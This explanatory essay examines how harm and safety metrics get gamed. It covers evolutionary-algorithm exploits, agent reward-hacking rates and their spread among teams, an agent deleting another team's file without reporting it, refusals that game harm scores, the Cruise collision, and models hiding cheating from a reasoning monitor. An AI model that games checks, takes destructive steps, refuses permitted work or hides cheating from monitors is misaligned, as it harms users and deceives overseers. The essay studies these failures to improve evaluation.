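*Embedded Agency* notes that the extremal variant of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply and often without warning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. If very large gaps are rare but not negligible, optimising the measure too far can become useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

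Suppose one design in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it a perfect safety score. If a designer chooses the highest-scoring of ten designs, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them is faulty. With 10,000 designs, the chance is over 99.99%. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to select a faulty design, which makes the result worse if the faulty designs are dangerous.

### The aircraft brake that registered no force

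Robert Feldt came across such a fault in a 1997 experiment, which Lehman, Clune and colleagues retell in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). When an aircraft lands on a carrier, it hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and pressure on the drums stops the aircraft. Feldt wanted software that would adjust the pressure to stop the aircraft quickly but gently. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many candidate programs, keeps the best and makes varied copies of them.

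Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator calculated that there was no stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot, and awarded a perfect score. On a real carrier, such forces could have killed the pilot.

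The first warning was an instant solution to a hard problem. A physical check would also have exposed the error, because an aircraft cannot stop with zero braking force. For example, a 20-tonne aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second and stops in 100 metres needs an average braking force of 490,000 newtons, which slows it at about 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity.

Fixing one flaw in a metric may leave another for the next search to find. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some grew into tall towers instead of jumping. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures grew a long pole with a heavy head, fell over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved the score nearly tenfold. Krcah could not see this from the scores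 and discovered it only by watching the creatures move.

### Staying under a limit

A limit gives an agent a reason to stay just below it, as with the robot that used its whole cost budget. An agent may also pass a test without staying below the limit in general.

In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from copying themselves any faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

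Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some programs now did the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so they sometimes passed by chance. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Repeating the test ten times would reduce this to 0.1%, but a program that did them a tenth of the time would still pass all ten tests 35% of the time. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of programs copied itself in the normal environment.

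In accident or cost data, a cluster of values just below the limit can be a sign of gaming. US companies must report some driverless-car crashes only if they expect more than $1,000 of damage. If a company estimated damage of $900 to $1,000 in 200 crashes and $1,000 to $1,100 in only 60, an auditor should check the repair bills. A cluster can also form because a limit is working as intended. For example, a robot with a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second will often travel just below it.

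Recording the full amount, not just whether it exceeds the limit, makes such clusters visible. The incentive remains, because a regulator still has to decide which crashes require a report.

### Moving harm to other people or times

An agent can also improve its score by shifting harm to someone the metric doesn't cover. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent did well as measured by free space, but it did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

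Harm can also move from one part of a person's body to another. In the drilling experiment with the fatigue limit, the robot turned the workpiece to shift the work to a different group of muscles. This is sensible if the system tracks all the muscles involved. If it tracked only the shoulder, the fatigue index would fall while the strain moved to the wrist, and an injury might appear only months after the test.

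Testers can look for harm that a metric misses by asking people the metric doesn't cover whether they are worse off, and by continuing to measure after the task ends. However, testers can only ask people they think might be affected, and the longer they keep measuring, the more other causes could explain a problem such as a sore wrist.

### Scoring well by doing nothing

Many harm metrics give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. Lehman and colleagues report two cases involving GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one, the score limited the computing time a program could use, so GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In the other, the test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

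Refusal is a language model's equivalent of doing nothing, and it can be harmful. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model could score well on a test that counts refusals while failing to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help.

A low harm score together with a low rate of completed tasks suggests that the agent scores well because it refuses too much. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. The harmless requests have to be tasks the agent ought to complete. Otherwise the test penalises an agent for stopping when it should, for example when it could finish only by breaking a rule.

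### How often current agents cheat

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent games the check on its work. The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

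According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. The result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way. The table gives some of the results, including several from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
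|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. The gap between 1% and 50% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could come from a few runs. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The first model has a specific fault that its developer could look for, while the second cheats unpredictably.

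Low rates add up over many tasks. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs, and a 98% chance in 500. This helps reconcile the tracker with an apparently contradictory result from July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. A model that rarely cheats can still be caught cheating over enough runs, and harder tasks may also lead to more cheating.

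Measured cheating rates depend on detection. NIST, the US standards institute, used software to search records of earlier tests for cheating and had people check each case it reported. It warns that the software may have missed other cases, so the figures may understate how often the models cheat.

### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent's cheating rate when it works alone may not hold when it works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

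When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid put agents in teams of four or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record when their instructions omitted it.

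Seeing a teammate's successful cheat had a larger effect. The next table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result does not show that Anthropic models in general resist copying.

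Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations, that agents treat acceptance as permission and that they learn a working method from the record. The second would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

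Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study larger groups, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round by design, and the record did not include whether the system had accepted its code. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

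Warnings from honest agents limited cheating. When 64 honest agents in a network posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. In small teams, one warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The evidence is mixed on whether the habit of cheating carries over to new work. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

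Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show that cheating can spread, but not how often it spreads in companies that use teams of agents. They also weaken the usual calculation for clean tests, which assumes that runs are independent, because a single failure may lead to dozens of others once agents can read one another's work.

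### Cheating rates are a proxy for harm

A cheating rate does not measure harm directly. Cheating on a practice problem may hurt nobody, and an agent can delete the wrong database by mistake without breaking any rules. Two agents with the same rate may also cheat very differently, one by exploiting a faulty test and the other by destroying a colleague's files.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives a rough idea of how misbehaviour relates to damage. The project collected 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents had misbehaved and used a language model to sort them by type and severity.

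| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

Of the reports, 6% involved reward hacking and 17% involved destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted project than a trivial annoyance, so severe cases may be over-represented. The figures can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per task, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

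In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports Gray Swan's argument that cheating is still worth measuring because it may predict worse behaviour when more is at stake. Measuring it is a reasonable precaution, but testing the argument would require comparing cheating rates with later losses.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise later hired to find the technical causes, found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

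The car then made several errors, which Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes:

1. The pedestrian fell out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that detects objects with laser light. The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.
2. The car classified the frontal impact as a side collision.
3. It therefore tried to pull over to the kerb instead of staying where it was.
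4. It also misjudged its own position and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

The car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. She survived with serious injuries. According to Fox Business, the report concluded that a human driver would have done better.

Pulling over can be a sensible response to a minor side collision because it clears the lane, but here the car did so in the wrong situation. A reaction metric that recorded only how soon the car acted after the impact would have missed this error, and a faster reaction would have given the car less time to correct it. Damage metrics could also mislead, because a crash count would include this as one crash and a severity estimate based on speed would rate a movement at 7.7 mph as minor.

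The warning sign is a mismatch between the car's log and the video of the event. Testers can therefore score whether the car understood the event and chose a suitable response, as well as how quickly it responded. They can also test what the car does after a collision. But they can only test situations they think of, and a pedestrian being thrown into the car's path by another vehicle is unusual. A rule to stay still after any impact would have helped here, but would be dangerous on a railway crossing.

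Outsiders may also misjudge the severity of an event because they have only part of the record. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise says one reason the department gave was that, at a meeting the morning after a crash, the company had not disclosed that its car had pulled forward and dragged a pedestrian.

Most public knowledge of the crash's technical causes comes from reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), whose analysis relies mainly on those reports, notes that Exponent's part is redacted. Exponent's findings are more credible because they are unfavourable to Cruise, which paid for them, but outsiders cannot check everything they are based on.

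### Low harm as evidence of good aims

A low harm count may mean that an agent avoids harm, or that it tries to cause harm and fails. For deliberate harm, the rate is

harmful runs = share of runs with an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

The two agents below have the same record today, but the last column shows what would happen if a more capable version of each succeeded in half its attempts.

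| | Attempts | Success rate | Harmful runs per 10,000 | With a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 run in 1,000 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Agent B | 1 run in 10 | 0.5% | 5 | 500 |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this problem for the company's own models. Its argument about misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what people intend, starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern the models' aims and the safeguards around them. The report acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

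METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

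The low risk may therefore not last. If it depends on what models cannot do, it has to be reassessed for each more capable model. Evidence that models have good aims might carry over better.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

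Counting attempts separately from successes would distinguish Agent A from Agent B. Some safety tests currently count blocked actions and failed attempts as safe, but a tester can record them as attempts instead. The tester has to notice them, though, and an agent that recognises it is being tested may not make any.

### Using several metrics at once

An agent that games one metric will often do badly on another, so using two metrics together can expose the gaming. A model that refuses everything scores well on a refusal count but badly on a measure of helpfulness. Similarly, a model that deletes shared files scores well on free disk space but badly in a survey of other teams.

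Using several metrics to catch gaming works only if the metrics can fail separately. If each of three independent checks misses 20% of gamed results, only 0.8% will get past all three. If the checks share a fault, 20% may still get past. Feldt's simulator calculated the stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, but it used the same faulty force for all four. A force sensor, a video recording and an injury report are less likely to fail together than three numbers from one simulator.

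Combining reaction, damage and stamina metrics into a single score lets an agent make up for a loss on one by gaining on another. Setting a minimum standard for each metric avoids this trade-off, but an agent can still aim to barely meet each standard. Adding metrics also makes it more likely that an honest agent fails one by chance.

### Keeping some measures out of training

A held-out measure is one that the designer does not use to train or select the agent. If the training score improves and the held-out score does not, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the training metric. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. However, this prevents outsiders from checking the items for mistakes, and faulty items and disagreements between evaluators can change a model's score.

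A measure stops being held out if designers keep using its results. Each time they change the agent after a poor score and retest it, they select for agents that pass the test. Ofria's programs adapted even to a test in a separate environment, because he used the test to decide which programs survived.

Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues that shows the same problem with monitoring. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained hard against it, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A designer who wants to rely on a monitor therefore has a reason to keep its verdict out of training, even though this gives up a way to discourage the cheating it finds.

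### Checking against real outcomes

Injury records, repair bills and refunds are harder to game than a simulated score because they come from the people who bear the harm. Suppose a company reports that its delivery robots' hard contacts with people fell from 400 to 200 a year. If contacts track injuries, injury claims should also fall by about half, say from 12 to 6. If there are 11 claims instead, an auditor should suspect the contact count, since 11 or more claims would occur only about 4% of the time when 6 are expected.

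A smaller company with two claims a year could learn almost nothing from this comparison. Claims also arrive months after the event, and a change in the rules for reporting or compensation can raise or lower them even if safety stays the same. If the audited company decides which records to hand over, an audit has the same weakness as the Cruise case, so auditors need direct access to the logs and some contact with the people affected.

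Auditors should not wait for the most severe harms to happen, and there may be no past cases to compare with. They have to rely on attempts, near misses and capability tests, which are themselves proxies.
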